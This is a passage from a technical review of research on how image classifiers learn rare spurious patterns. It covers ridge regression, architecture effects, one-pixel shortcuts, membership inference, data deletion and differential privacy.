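Ridge reduces the model's relative reliance on the pattern when the feature is noisy and increases it when the feature is precise. In the precise case, the prediction difference itself rises before it falls. As ridge increases, relative reliance approaches gS/A, or 2.5%, in both cases, so no amount of ridge removes the link. Ridge lowers relative reliance when σ_inv² is greater than σ_sp² + g(1−γ)S, a condition that a rare pattern in a low-noise corner probably meets.

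Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, found the same rise and fall in a different model, with finite data and a widespread correlation. Their label depends only on the real feature and independent noise. They measured reliance by pairing each spurious feature with an unrelated real feature and calculating how much the output still varied with the original label. Average reliance was zero without a ridge penalty, rose as the penalty λ increased, and disappeared again once λ was large enough to shrink the whole output.

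This result differs from the worked example, where reliance was greatest at λ = 0, because the spurious feature provides different information in the two models. In the regression studied by Bombari and Mondelli, it adds no information about the label once the real feature is known. In the model of Yang and colleagues, the real feature is a noisy indicator of the label, so the spurious feature adds information whenever σ_inv² is above zero. If σ_inv² is zero, the corrected formula also gives no reliance at λ = 0 and some reliance when λ is positive.

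Bombari and Mondelli show that under certain conditions on the data, including enough examples relative to the number of inputs, the λ that minimises error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning λ for ordinary test error can therefore strengthen the link.

The other result concerns models with far more weights than examples. They prove that a random-features model of this kind, with no explicit penalty, gives nearly the same outputs as linear regression with a positive one:

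effective λ = 2μ̃²d / (μ₁²n)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs in each of the two features, and μ̃²/μ₁² measures how far the activation function is from a straight line. With 2,000 examples, d = 400 and the tanh activation, the effective λ is about 0.05. So a wide model may have a penalty even when its designer sets none. A two-layer network whose weights were all trained also relied on the spurious correlation with almost no regularisation.

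### What the model leaves out

Yang and colleagues say they do not claim their analysis carries over to neural networks. For rare patterns, its most important simplification is assuming infinite data, because this replaces a few particular pictures with their average. In the worked example, outputs for the target class fall short of the label by one third on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The shortfall of a single randomly chosen example would be negative about one time in four, and the average shortfall of three would be negative about one time in nine. In those cases, the link would tend to point away from the target class.

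The shortfall can be negative only because squared error penalises an output above +1, even though that output is on the correct side. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, always pushes the output for an altered picture further towards its label, though only weakly once the network is confident. With cross-entropy, chance would therefore affect the strength of the link more than its direction.

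The model also solves directly for the best weights instead of simulating training. Under plain gradient descent, the pattern's weights approach their final values at a rate of about q + gS per unit of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. With three S3 pictures in 60,000 and q near zero, the rate is 0.00125. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights would need about 80,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to their final values. Quiet pixels lower the number of examples needed at the optimum, but the pattern is still slow to learn.

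Finally, the pattern in the linear model has its own coordinates, whereas the planted patterns lie on top of the picture. A square on a black corner comes close to having its own coordinates, but R3 does not. When no training examples are altered, b is zero in the linear model and the pattern has no effect, but real networks often react to R3 even then.

### What changes in a two-layer network

A linear model learns from fixed inputs, whereas a network also has to build the features it uses. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case where this difference matters. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the exclusive-or function, or XOR), which no linear rule can compute. The third number is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a minority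 share m of examples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers of a ReLU network with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They prove that if the share of minority examples, which are counterexamples to the shortcut, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even with enough training data for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

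The proof follows the weights through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each unit's weight on the spurious feature comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow at a similar rate but with a much smaller head start.
3. Once the network classifies the majority confidently, those examples produce little error. The growth of the spurious weights slows, and the XOR weights, which needed the same errors to grow, almost stop.

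The paper also calls the changes between these stages phase transitions, but they occur over training time, so they are not evidence for a threshold in the number of spurious examples.

Counterexamples are what allow the network to recover. In simulations with 100 inputs and a larger share of counterexamples, the spurious weights first grew and then shrank, and some units began to learn the XOR rule around step 500. The network divided into units for the rule and units for the shortcut, and it kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for one unit gives the rate at which the XOR weights grow once the spurious weight has settled:

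R = 2m(1−m) log[(1−m)/m]

This is 0.40 for m = 0.1, 0.09 for m = 0.01, and 0.014 for m = 0.001. The spurious weight settles at the square root of log[(1−m)/m], which grows without limit as m approaches zero, so the data puts no limit on the weight when there are no counterexamples.

This shortcut is present in every example, so the result does not apply directly to a pattern in three pictures. A rare pattern can't suppress the real feature in this way, because almost all the pictures lack it and the network has to classify them by other means. The real feature probably suppresses the pattern instead, so the pattern would gain most of its weight early in training, before the network can recognise the digit.

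The linear formula uses only the error that remains at the end of training, so it may underestimate the link when the real feature is slow to learn. One test would be to train one network with the altered pictures from the start, add them to another network's training only after it has learnt to classify clean pictures, and compare the spurious scores after both networks have been shown the altered pictures the same number of times.

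## How the architecture and its sensitivity to the input matter

The linear model and the first layer of an MLP give each pixel its own weights, while a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture. Yang and colleagues found that MLPs learnt S3 from few examples and that deep convolutional networks hardly learnt it. They attribute this to how sensitive each architecture is to its input, but their own measurements seem to contradict that.

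### Eight networks

They trained three MLPs and a small CNN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and three ResNets and VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Data | Parameters | Response to S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small MLP | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 203,530 | Learnt from fewer than 100 examples |
| MLP | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 335,114 | Learnt from fewer than 100 examples |
| Large MLP | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 932,362 | Learnt from fewer than 100 examples |
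| Small CNN | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 312,202 | Needed somewhat more examples |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 269,722 | Score close to zero |
| ResNet32 | CIFAR-10 | 464,154 | Score close to zero |
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 1,727,962 | Score close to zero |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 134,301,514 | Score close to zero |

The two larger MLPs may have three hidden layers each, rather than the two the paper states. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs has 269,322 parameters. Adding a third hidden layer of 256 units brings the total to 335,114, which matches the reported count exactly. The count for the large MLP also fits three layers.

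The comparison between the MLPs and the small CNN is the most reliable, because these networks trained on the same pictures with the same learning rate. The networks on CIFAR-10 classified colour photographs instead, random cropping and mirroring moved the planted square during training, and the optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent, which made networks slightly less susceptible than Adam did. Yang and colleagues trained no MLP on CIFAR-10 and no ResNet on MNIST, so something other than the architecture may have kept the ResNets from learning S3.

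VGG16 was slightly less affected than the ResNets overall, but it was trained with a learning rate of 0.01 rather than the ResNets' 0.1, because it failed to train at the higher rate.

### More parameters

Network size made little difference within a family. The large MLP has 4.6 times as many parameters as the small one, and ResNet110 has 6.4 times as many as ResNet20, yet the scores within each family were similar. Between families, the larger network was sometimes less susceptible. The small CNN has 1.5 times as many parameters as the small MLP and needed more examples to learn S3. VGG16 has about 500 times as many parameters as ResNet20.

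That last ratio exaggerates the difference in capacity. The parameter count for VGG16 is for the standard version, which takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with ten outputs. About 103 million of those parameters are in one layer that takes 512 features from each of 49 positions. The earlier layers reduce a CIFAR-10 picture to a single position, and common implementations fill the other 48 with copies. If Yang and colleagues used such an implementation on pictures at their original size, a layer with about 2 million parameters could have computed the same outputs.

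Yang and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger models relied more on widespread correlations. Sagawa's group trained ResNet10 models on CelebA to classify hair as blond or not. As they increased the network's width from 1 to 96, the error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to over 60%, although the average error fell. On Waterbirds, they trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a ResNet18. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, but at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training picture.

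They suggest that a large model can use the background to classify most pictures and memorise the few birds that don't fit, whereas a small model cannot memorise these exceptions and has to learn a feature that works for them too. Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples supported this account. Larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was big enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the real one. When the groups were the same size, larger models did better.

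The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Sagawa and colleagues found the effect of model size when training with reweighting, which penalises mistakes on the exceptions more heavily. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size. Yang and colleagues used ordinary training, so the most comparable result in the earlier paper also shows no clear advantage for small models. Yang and colleagues suggest only that the type of correlation might explain the disagreement. The type probably matters, because a planted pattern that appears in only one class has no exceptions for a large model to memorise.

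### Shared filters and position

The MLP may have an advantage with S3 on MNIST because clean digits hardly change its weights for the black corner. In a CNN, the filters that respond to the edges of a white square also respond to digit strokes, so every clean image adjusts them. To connect the square with the digit zero, the CNN has to rely on later layers that still carry information about where an edge was in the image.

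The small CNN's parameter count matches a network with four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, which hold 79% of the parameters. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of 16 regions of the picture, so the network can learn that an edge in the top left region means "zero". This could explain why the small CNN needed only somewhat more examples than the MLPs.

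ResNets of the kind used on CIFAR-10 discard most of this information. They reduce the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of features and then average over the 64 positions. A 5-by-5-pixel square covers about four of those positions, while noise over the whole picture covers all of them. Each position also depends on nearby parts of the picture, so the square affects more than four, but averaging still weakens it more than it weakens the noise. That fits the finding that ResNet20 learnt R3 from three pictures and barely responded to S3.

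Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because VGG16 did not learn S3 either. VGG16 shrinks the picture mainly by max pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small area, so one bright square won't necessarily fade. The photographs may be part of the reason, since they rarely have a black corner where the square would stand out.

### Removing pixels

Yang and colleagues propose a different reason. They suggest that a few pixels can greatly change the predictions of some architectures, while other architectures need many pixels for the same effect. Architectures that are sensitive to a few pixels should also respond strongly to a small spurious pattern.

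To test this, they trained each network on unaltered data. They then set randomly chosen non-zero pixels in each picture to zero, increasing the share removed from 0% to 100% in steps of two percentage points. At each step they recorded the predicted probability of the correct class, averaged over 500 pictures. They called a network insensitive if this probability stayed high.

On MNIST, the MLPs still gave the correct class an average probability of about 0.9 after half of the non-zero pixels were removed, while the CNN gave it a lower probability. Based on the results from all the datasets, Yang and colleagues rank the MLPs as the least sensitive, followed by the CNN, and then the ResNets and VGG16, which are about equally sensitive.

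By this test, the MLPs were the least sensitive to the input and the most susceptible to S3, while the ResNets and VGG16 were the most sensitive and the least susceptible. This is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the paper's first version, that architectures "more sensitive to the input" are more susceptible to rare spurious correlations. They also write that the order matches their observation, but it is reversed.

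The third version no longer makes this claim in its abstract. Its main text mentions architecture only briefly, stating that changing it does not remove rare spurious correlations and that networks with more parameters are not always more vulnerable. The appendix still includes the same ranking and suggests that sensitive models may be more susceptible to small patterns.

### Losing many pixels and gaining a few

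The hypothesis could still be right, because the experiment measured the response to losing many pixels, while the hypothesis is about the response to a few added ones.

A simple example shows how far apart these can be. Take a linear classifier for ten digits, with no constant terms, that gives the correct digit a lead of 7 in raw score over each of the others. The probability of the correct digit is then

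1 / (1 + 9e⁻⁷) = 0.99

Removing half of the non-zero pixels at random halves the lead on average, from 7 to 3.5, which lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.79. If all the weights are doubled, the lead falls from 14 to 7, and the probability is still 0.99. The test would therefore rank the doubled classifier as less sensitive, although any added pattern changes its raw scores by twice as much. The MLPs may simply have had larger leads than the CNN.

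One can also read the result as support for the hypothesis. If a network's confidence is still 90% after half of the digit is removed, a small part of the digit must be enough evidence for it. If an MLP can classify a picture as a zero from a few pixels, a small square might be enough too. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) makes the related point that a function with low sensitivity has redundant information spread across its input. On this reading, MLPs are the architecture that responds to small amounts of evidence, and it is a mistake to call them insensitive.

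Theoretical work usually avoids the ambiguity by changing one part of the input at a time. For a function that takes a string of zeros and ones, sensitivity is the number of digits that would change the output if flipped individually, typically averaged over inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) uses this kind of measure to compare untrained networks with random weights. Transformers tended to be less sensitive than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. So architecture can affect sensitivity even before training, but that experiment did not use pictures or planted patterns.

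With S3, the pixel-removal test also hardly ever changes the black corner that contains the square, because it removes only non-zero pixels. It therefore gives no information about how a network responds there.

Removing pixels also affects MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures differently. Only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are non-zero, so removing half of them turns around 75 pixels into ordinary black background. Almost every pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph is non-zero, so removing half leaves hundreds of black dots, which add sharp edges that weren't in the training data. The ResNets may have lost confidence because of these dots, and an MLP might have too on the same photographs.

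Finally, the ranking has only three distinct levels, so even if sensitivity and susceptibility were unrelated, their rankings would match exactly or be exact opposites one time in three.

### One pixel in every picture

Convolutional networks can learn patterns much smaller than S3 if the patterns are common enough. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, with its own position and colour for each class. For each class, they searched for the change that was largest relative to its variance within the class, much as the linear model favours a strong pattern on pixels that vary little. They then tested the networks on unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 10% accuracy.

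| Network | Trained on clean pictures | Trained with one changed pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5, a small CNN | 70.3% | 22.2% |
| ResNet18 | 94.0% | 15.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.1% | 11.5% |
| CVT, a compact vision transformer | 87.5% | 18.2% |
| CCT, a compact vision transformer | 89.0% | 18.0% |

To check that the networks had learnt the pixel, Wu and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes between classes. ResNet18 classified pictures by the pixel instead of the object 72% of the time.

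Size again made no consistent difference. Six WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer, had between 0.37 million and 146 million parameters. Their accuracy on clean pictures varied between 15% and 22%, with no trend by size. However, the networks were all close to guessing, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

These results make it unlikely that the ResNets failed to learn S3 because they could not detect it. ResNet18 learnt a single pixel even though it averages over positions and its training included random cropping and mirroring. The pixel was more useful than S3 because it was changed in every picture, so a network could fit the whole training set without recognising any objects. S3 appeared in only a few aeroplanes, and the network still had to learn to recognise the other pictures. Increasing the share of altered pictures in a class from 1% to 100%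 would show at what point a ResNet begins to use the square.

Stronger augmentation disrupted a small pattern much more than a spread-out one. Wu and colleagues compared their single changed pixel with faint noise that covered the whole picture and was designed to be easy to learn. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training picture, raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 15.6% to 61.7% with the pixel, but only from 19.6% to 25.8% with the noise. Changing four pixels instead of one made the pattern harder to disrupt, and accuracy under Cutout was only 20.2%.

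Adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures with small changes chosen to mislead it, had the opposite effect. Accuracy was 83.0% with the noise and 11.1% with the pixel. This is partly because the changes in adversarial training had the same maximum strength per pixel as the noise, while the single pixel could change by any amount. Still, a comparison of S3 with R3 under only one type of augmentation may reflect the augmentation as much as the network.

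### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into small patches, called tokens, and adds a code for each patch's position. Its layers then combine information from all the patches. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) describes CNNs as building on local correlations and ViTs as using both local and long-range ones. The most direct comparison so far used a small pattern, so it did not test whether ViTs pick up spread-out patterns easily, as this difference suggests they might.

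Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained MLPs, CNNs and ViTs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to the training pictures, in a different place for each class, and compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the patches. On every dataset, the gap was largest for ViTs, smaller for MLPs and smallest for CNNs.

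This is better evidence about MLPs and CNNs than the comparison across datasets by Yang and colleagues, and it gives the same order. But the task may have favoured networks that keep track of position, because every class had the same white patch and only its location identified the class. A ViT receives an explicit code for location and an MLP has separate weights for each pixel, whereas a CNN tends to lose information about location as it pools. In the experiments with S3, only one class had the square, so a network could learn the link from its presence alone.

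The result for ViTs is also hard to reconcile with the one-pixel experiment, where two compact transformers were misled about as badly as the CNNs. ViTs usually need more data than CNNs to learn to recognise objects, and a network that is poor at recognising the object gains more from a patch. Differences in training could matter too, since Suhail and Sethi found that higher learning rates and longer training increased reliance on the patch in all three architectures. VGG16's lower learning rate could therefore explain its slightly lower scores in the experiments on rare patterns.

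Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found that the way a ViT was trained substantially affected how much it relied on spurious cues, even when the architecture was the same. The study used ViTs trained with and without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested the effect of removing one token at a time. Removing single tokens is closer to the hypothesis of Yang and colleagues than removing half of the pixels, because it measures how much the network depends on one small area.

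The white patch and the single pixel both appeared throughout the training data, so neither experiment can show how many spurious examples a ViT needs, or whether the architectures would rank in the same order if the pattern appeared in just three images.

### Testing the hypothesis directly

A direct test would measure how strongly a clean network responds to the planted pattern itself, then compare that response with the number of examples the same architecture needs to learn the spurious correlation. All the networks should be trained on the same dataset, with the same optimiser and no augmentation. MNIST would be convenient because networks need few examples to learn S3 there.

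In the first stage, the experimenter would train each network without altered pictures, then add the pattern p to test pictures and calculate

sensitivity = average of |m(clip(x + p)) − m(x)| / ‖clip(x + p) − x‖

where m is the raw score of the target class minus the average raw score of the other classes. Dividing by the size of the change gives the response per unit of added pattern. The result should also be divided by the network's typical lead on clean pictures, since otherwise doubling all the weights would double the sensitivity without changing any answers.

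The second stage would repeat the training with increasing numbers of altered pictures to find how many each architecture needs. If the hypothesis is right, the architectures most sensitive to S3 should need the fewest. Repeating both stages with noise scaled to S3's norm, which is 5 on MNIST, would show whether the architectures' order depends on how spread out the pattern is.

Five architectures would be a reasonable minimum, because two unrelated rankings of five agree perfectly only one time in 120. They could also differ from each other in known ways:

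- an MLP
- a locally connected network, which has small filters like a CNN but different weights at each position
- a CNN that ends in fully connected layers
- a CNN that ends by averaging over positions
- a small ViT

If learning is slower because the filters are shared, the locally connected network should need about as few examples as the MLP, and both CNNs should need more. If it is slower mainly because position is lost, only the CNN that averages should need many more.

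A clean network's response to the corner may still be a poor guide to what it would learn there, because an MLP's response to S3 before it has trained on any altered picture is partly due to chance, as with the two-moons networks. As a third measurement, the experimenter could therefore train the clean network for one step on a single altered picture and record how much more the target-class score rises on other pictures with the square than on the same pictures without it. This is close to the feature alignment in Bombari and Mondelli's theory, and it measures how easily a link forms rather than how the network responds before one exists.

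## What a few spurious examples do to accuracy and privacy, and what reduces the effect

A developer who tests a classifier only on ordinary pictures is unlikely to notice that it has learnt a rare spurious correlation. The damage appears when someone adds the pattern to other pictures or tries to infer what was in the training data. Yang and colleagues found that weight decay and input noise weaken the learnt correlation without removing it, and that deleting the altered pictures after training leaves it almost unchanged.

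### Accuracy with and without the pattern

Clean test accuracy barely moved in the main experiments. The first version of the paper gives its range over all the networks, including the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained with 5,000 altered pictures:

| Dataset | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 0.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.9% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 0.5 points |
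| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 85.7% | 84.6% | 0.3 points |

On MNIST, the best and worst networks differ by 70 correct answers on the 10,000 test pictures, and some of that difference is due to random seeds. A learned link between the pattern and the digit zero can hardly affect test accuracy, because no ordinary test picture contains the pattern. The link would stay hidden even if the pattern were as common in the test set as in training. A hundred zeros with the pattern among 60,000 training pictures would correspond to about 17 such zeros in the test set, and the link would help the network classify those correctly.

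Yang and colleagues measured the damage by adding the pattern to test pictures from the other classes and counting how many the network classified correctly. This measure, called spurious test accuracy, fell further once the training set had around 10 to 100 altered pictures. The paper gives the wrong percentages for those counts. The correct figures are 0.017% to 0.17% for a training set of 60,000 and 0.02% to 0.2% for CIFAR-10.

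Strong patterns such as R3 lower accuracy even in a network that never trained on them, so only the additional drop in a network trained on altered pictures is evidence of a link. Subtracting the first network's drop can still underestimate that link. If noise already makes a network mistake a seven for a nine, learning to connect noise with the digit zero may change the wrong answer from nine to zero without changing accuracy. An experimenter can catch this by also counting how many wrong answers are the target class.

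Yang and colleagues point out that someone who knows about a spurious pattern could deliberately add it to a picture to make the trained network fail. They also raise a fairness concern, that a network may learn false associations about a whole minority group if the training set includes only a few of its members.

### Working out what was in the training data

The third version of the paper adds a membership inference attack, in which an outsider tries to tell whether the network trained on a given picture. Yang and colleagues divided each dataset into four equal parts. They added the pattern to some pictures in one part, trained the target network on that part, and held a second part out of training. The attacker used the other two parts in the same way to train and test a shadow network, which stands in for the target and whose training data the attacker knows.

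The attacker uses the shadow network to learn how outputs differ between pictures that were in training and pictures that were not. The attack is a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Its inputs are the network's output for a picture and whether the network classified that picture correctly. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target network.

Such attacks do poorly on networks that hardly overfit. Suppose a network correctly classifies all its training pictures and 98% of new ones. On an equal mix of training and new pictures, an attacker who guesses "in training" whenever the network is right would be correct 51% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. If the network's accuracy on new pictures were 84.6%, the average for CIFAR-10 in the table above, the attacker would be correct 58% of the time.

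Spurious examples were easier to identify as training data when there were only a few of them, probably because a network trained on one or two noisy zeros learns those particular pictures better than it learns how to handle noisy zeros in general. With hundreds of them, it learns a general rule and treats noisy zeros the same way whether or not they were in the training set. The damage to accuracy, however, grows with the number of altered pictures. A pattern too rare to change many answers can therefore still make the pictures that contain it identifiable as training data.

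The target network trained on a quarter of each dataset, so each altered picture made up about four times as large a share of its training data as in the main experiments. Smaller training sets also increase overfitting, which makes membership attacks easier. The scores from the main experiments and the attack results therefore come from somewhat different networks.

The membership attack also differs from the danger that the pink background suggests. A membership attacker already has the picture and wants to know whether the network trained on it, while someone who tests for pink backgrounds has no picture and hopes to learn that the training data contained such a photograph. The first version of the paper acknowledges that its results show only that the correlation exists and are not a practical attack. The membership experiment starts from complete pictures, so it doesn't show that an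 attack would work without them.

### Weight decay, input noise and clipping

Yang and colleagues tested weight decay, random noise added to the training inputs, and gradient clipping, each at a range of strengths, using S3 and R3 as the patterns. They chose weight decay because it discourages a network from putting weight on rare features. The idea of adding noise came from privacy research, where noise limits the influence of any small group of examples. They included gradient clipping to show that not every such method helps.

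Stronger weight decay and noise lowered the spurious score but did not eliminate the link. The linear model predicts the same direction of effect when the real feature is noisy. Gradient clipping did not lower the score without also reducing accuracy.

Each of these scores is an average over networks trained with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 100 altered pictures. If a method halves the average, it may have halved the score at every count, or it may have removed the link completely at up to ten pictures and done nothing at 100. The second result would be much better for someone worried about a single stray photograph, so these experiments are worth repeating with a separate curve for each count.

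Weight decay can also change the spurious score without weakening the link between the pattern and the target class. It tends to shrink all of a network's raw scores, which makes its probabilities less extreme. Suppose a picture's correct class leads each of nine others by 7 in raw score, and the pattern adds 5 to the target class. The pattern then raises the target class's probability by 0.12. If all the raw scores shrink by half, the rise is 0.20, and if they shrink to a tenth, it is 0.05. The spurious score counts a rise only if it exceeds 0.1, so moderate shrinkage would strengthen the apparent effect and heavy shrinkage would hide it. The network's top answer is the same in all three cases, so spurious test accuracy is a useful check on whether weight decay has weakened the link.

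Input noise works directly against a link between R3 and one class because R3 is itself noise. Training on randomly speckled pictures from every class teaches a network that speckle is a poor predictor of the label. This cannot explain the fall with S3, which is a square, but the R3 result may overstate how well input noise would work against an ordinary background.

Clipping scales down the gradient, the list of weight changes that would reduce the error fastest, whenever its norm exceeds a limit. In a separate comparison with three and ten altered pictures, a limit of 0.1 gave about the same spurious scores as no limit. This is expected because the network computes one gradient for a whole batch, so clipping shrinks the contributions of altered and unaltered pictures by the same factor. Adam then rescales each step, which undoes most of the shrinkage.

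Networks trained with Adam were slightly more susceptible to spurious correlations than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.01 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Adam used 0.01 and gradient descent with ResNets used 0.1. These two rates are not directly comparable because Adam rescales its steps, but the comparison still does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

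### Measures against overfitting

Hartley and Tsaftaris reached a more pessimistic conclusion about different methods. They tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step; batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a common mean and spread within a batch; and data augmentation. One picture in each network's training set contained the letter A. The table gives the average memorisation score M for the networks with positive scores.

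| Method | MNIST, MLP | Fashion-MNIST, MLP | CIFAR-10, small CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0013 | 0.0093 | 0.018 |
| Dropout | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.38 |
| Augmentation | 0.0033 | 0.0065 | 0.13 |
| Dropout and augmentation | 0.0013 | 0.029 | 0.44 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.039 | 0.00097 | 1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, every method raised the average, and batch normalisation raised it 94-fold. The differences on Fashion-MNIST were not statistically significant. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that augmentation strengthens the effect because the network trains on a slightly different version of the altered picture in each epoch, as if there were many altered pictures instead of one.

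The paper concludes that these methods make memorisation more likely, but its table does not show this because it leaves out every network with a score of zero or less. If dropout prevented the weakest cases of memorisation and left the strong ones unchanged, the average of the remaining scores would rise even though fewer networks had memorised. Comparing the share of networks with a positive score, with and without each method, would show whether memorisation became more likely.

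The two studies do not contradict each other, since neither tested the other's main methods and their scores measure different things. The spurious score counts only changes towards the target class, whereas M, which is measured on pictures from an unrelated dataset, responds to any change in the probabilities. M also has no upper limit, so a network that gives more extreme probabilities can have a much larger M for a similar shift in raw scores. Subtracting the effect of random patches removes a general sensitivity to patches, but not this difference in scale. Some of the 94-fold increase could come from batch normalisation changing a network's confidence on unfamiliar pictures.

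Both studies found that augmentation, the only method they share, did not stop networks from learning R3 or the letter. Developers can't assume that the standard measures against overfitting also work against rare patterns.

### Why deletion left the link in place

If someone identifies the altered pictures after training, they can delete them and train a new network from scratch. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed methods that use less and try to turn the existing network into the one that retraining would have produced. These methods have a practical use because privacy law lets people ask a company to remove their data, which Yang and colleagues take to include removing it from trained models.

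Yang and colleagues tested two such methods on networks trained with R3 in 3, 5, 10, 20 or 100 pictures. Incremental retraining trained the network for another 70 epochs, as many as in the original training, but without the altered pictures. The other method, group influence functions, calculates a single correction to the weights. With both methods, the spurious score stayed close to its original value on all three datasets. The curves before and after incremental retraining were so similar that they had to be shifted slightly in the plot to keep both visible.

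Continued training probably fails because the remaining pictures do little to correct the link between the noise and the label. Deleting the altered zeros removes the examples that taught this link but does not add noisy pictures with other labels, and the linear model shows how much such counterexamples matter. After 70 epochs the network also classifies most clean pictures confidently, so they produce little error and small updates.

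The learning rate may also be part of the reason. It started at 0.01 and fell tenfold at epochs 40, 50 and 60, ending at 0.00001. If the additional training continued at that rate, the weights could not move far. Restarting at 0.01 would be a stronger test. Souly and colleagues, however, found that language models slowly lost a planted link during further training on clean data.

Group influence functions start from the trained weights θ and estimate the weights without the deleted examples:

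new θ ≈ θ + (1/N) × H⁻¹ × (sum of the deleted examples' loss gradients)

N is the number of training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The problem is that a well-trained network already fits the altered pictures, so their gradients are close to zero.

A case with a single weight shows how small the correction can be. Suppose that the weight responds only to the pattern and adds 5 to the raw score of the target class. Three of 60,000 training pictures carry the pattern, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.99 for its correct label. With the two-class cross-entropy loss, the formula lowers the pattern's contribution by

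(n/N)(1 − p) / [(n/N)p(1 − p) + δ]

where n = 3, p = 0.99, and δ is a small constant that programmers usually add because H is otherwise hard to invert. With δ = 0, the correction is about 1, which leaves 4 of the original 5. With δ = 0.01, it is 0.00005. Real retraining would remove all 5, because nothing else in the data supports that weight. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and removing a learnt link is a large one.

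Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found influence functions can be unreliable in deep networks. Their own result covers one pattern and two methods from 2020 or earlier, so it does not rule out that newer methods do better. They recommend planting a rare pattern as a routine check on any deletion method. The score after deletion should be compared with the score of a network trained without the pattern. For R3, that network's score may be above zero, because noise disturbs even a clean network.

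Some deletion methods add noise to mathematically guarantee that nobody can statistically tell the corrected model from a retrained one. These methods mostly apply to simpler models whose loss has a single lowest point, and Yang and colleagues know of no efficient method with such a guarantee for neural networks.

### What differential privacy guarantees

One provable way to prevent a network from learning a rare correlation is differential privacy, a limit on how much any one example can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single example, and let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set W of possible trained networks,

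P(A(D) in W) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in W)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual method for neural networks clips the gradient of each example separately, then adds random noise to the total before each step. Clipping each gradient separately limits the influence of each example, which the ordinary clipping that Yang and colleagues tested does not do. Practical versions also allow a small probability that the limit set by ε fails.

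W can be any set of networks, such as all those with a high spurious score. If training without the altered picture produces such a network 5% of the time, adding the picture can raise that to at most 14% when ε = 1. The same guarantee limits membership inference. On an equal mix of pictures from inside and outside the training set, no attacker can be right more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1 and 52% for ε = 0.1.

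The protection weakens quickly as the number of altered pictures grows, because the factor for k of them is e^(kε):

| Altered pictures | Largest factor, ε = 1 | Largest factor, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 22,000 |

With ε = 1 and three altered pictures, a probability of 5% could rise to 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection at the count that was enough for R3. With ε = 0.1, it still gives some protection at ten pictures but not at 100. These are worst-case limits, and a network trained this way may resist a pattern far better than its guarantee requires. Measuring the spurious score of such networks at each count would show how much better.

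The noise added for differential privacy can reduce accuracy significantly. Part of that loss is hard to avoid, because differential privacy limits what a network can learn from any one picture, whether it contains a spurious feature or is the only example of a rare kind of bird. Hartley and Tsaftaris cite work by Feldman and Zhang which found that networks classify unusual pictures better when they memorise similar rare training examples.

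### Newer methods and rare patterns

Other remedies involve finding the harmful examples, which requires an assumption about how they differ from the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that these assumptions can conflict. One defence against deliberately planted patterns assumes that the altered examples have a lower training loss than clean ones, while a method for removing bias assumes that examples with the spurious feature are harder to learn. Either assumption can hold, depending on the pattern and the image.

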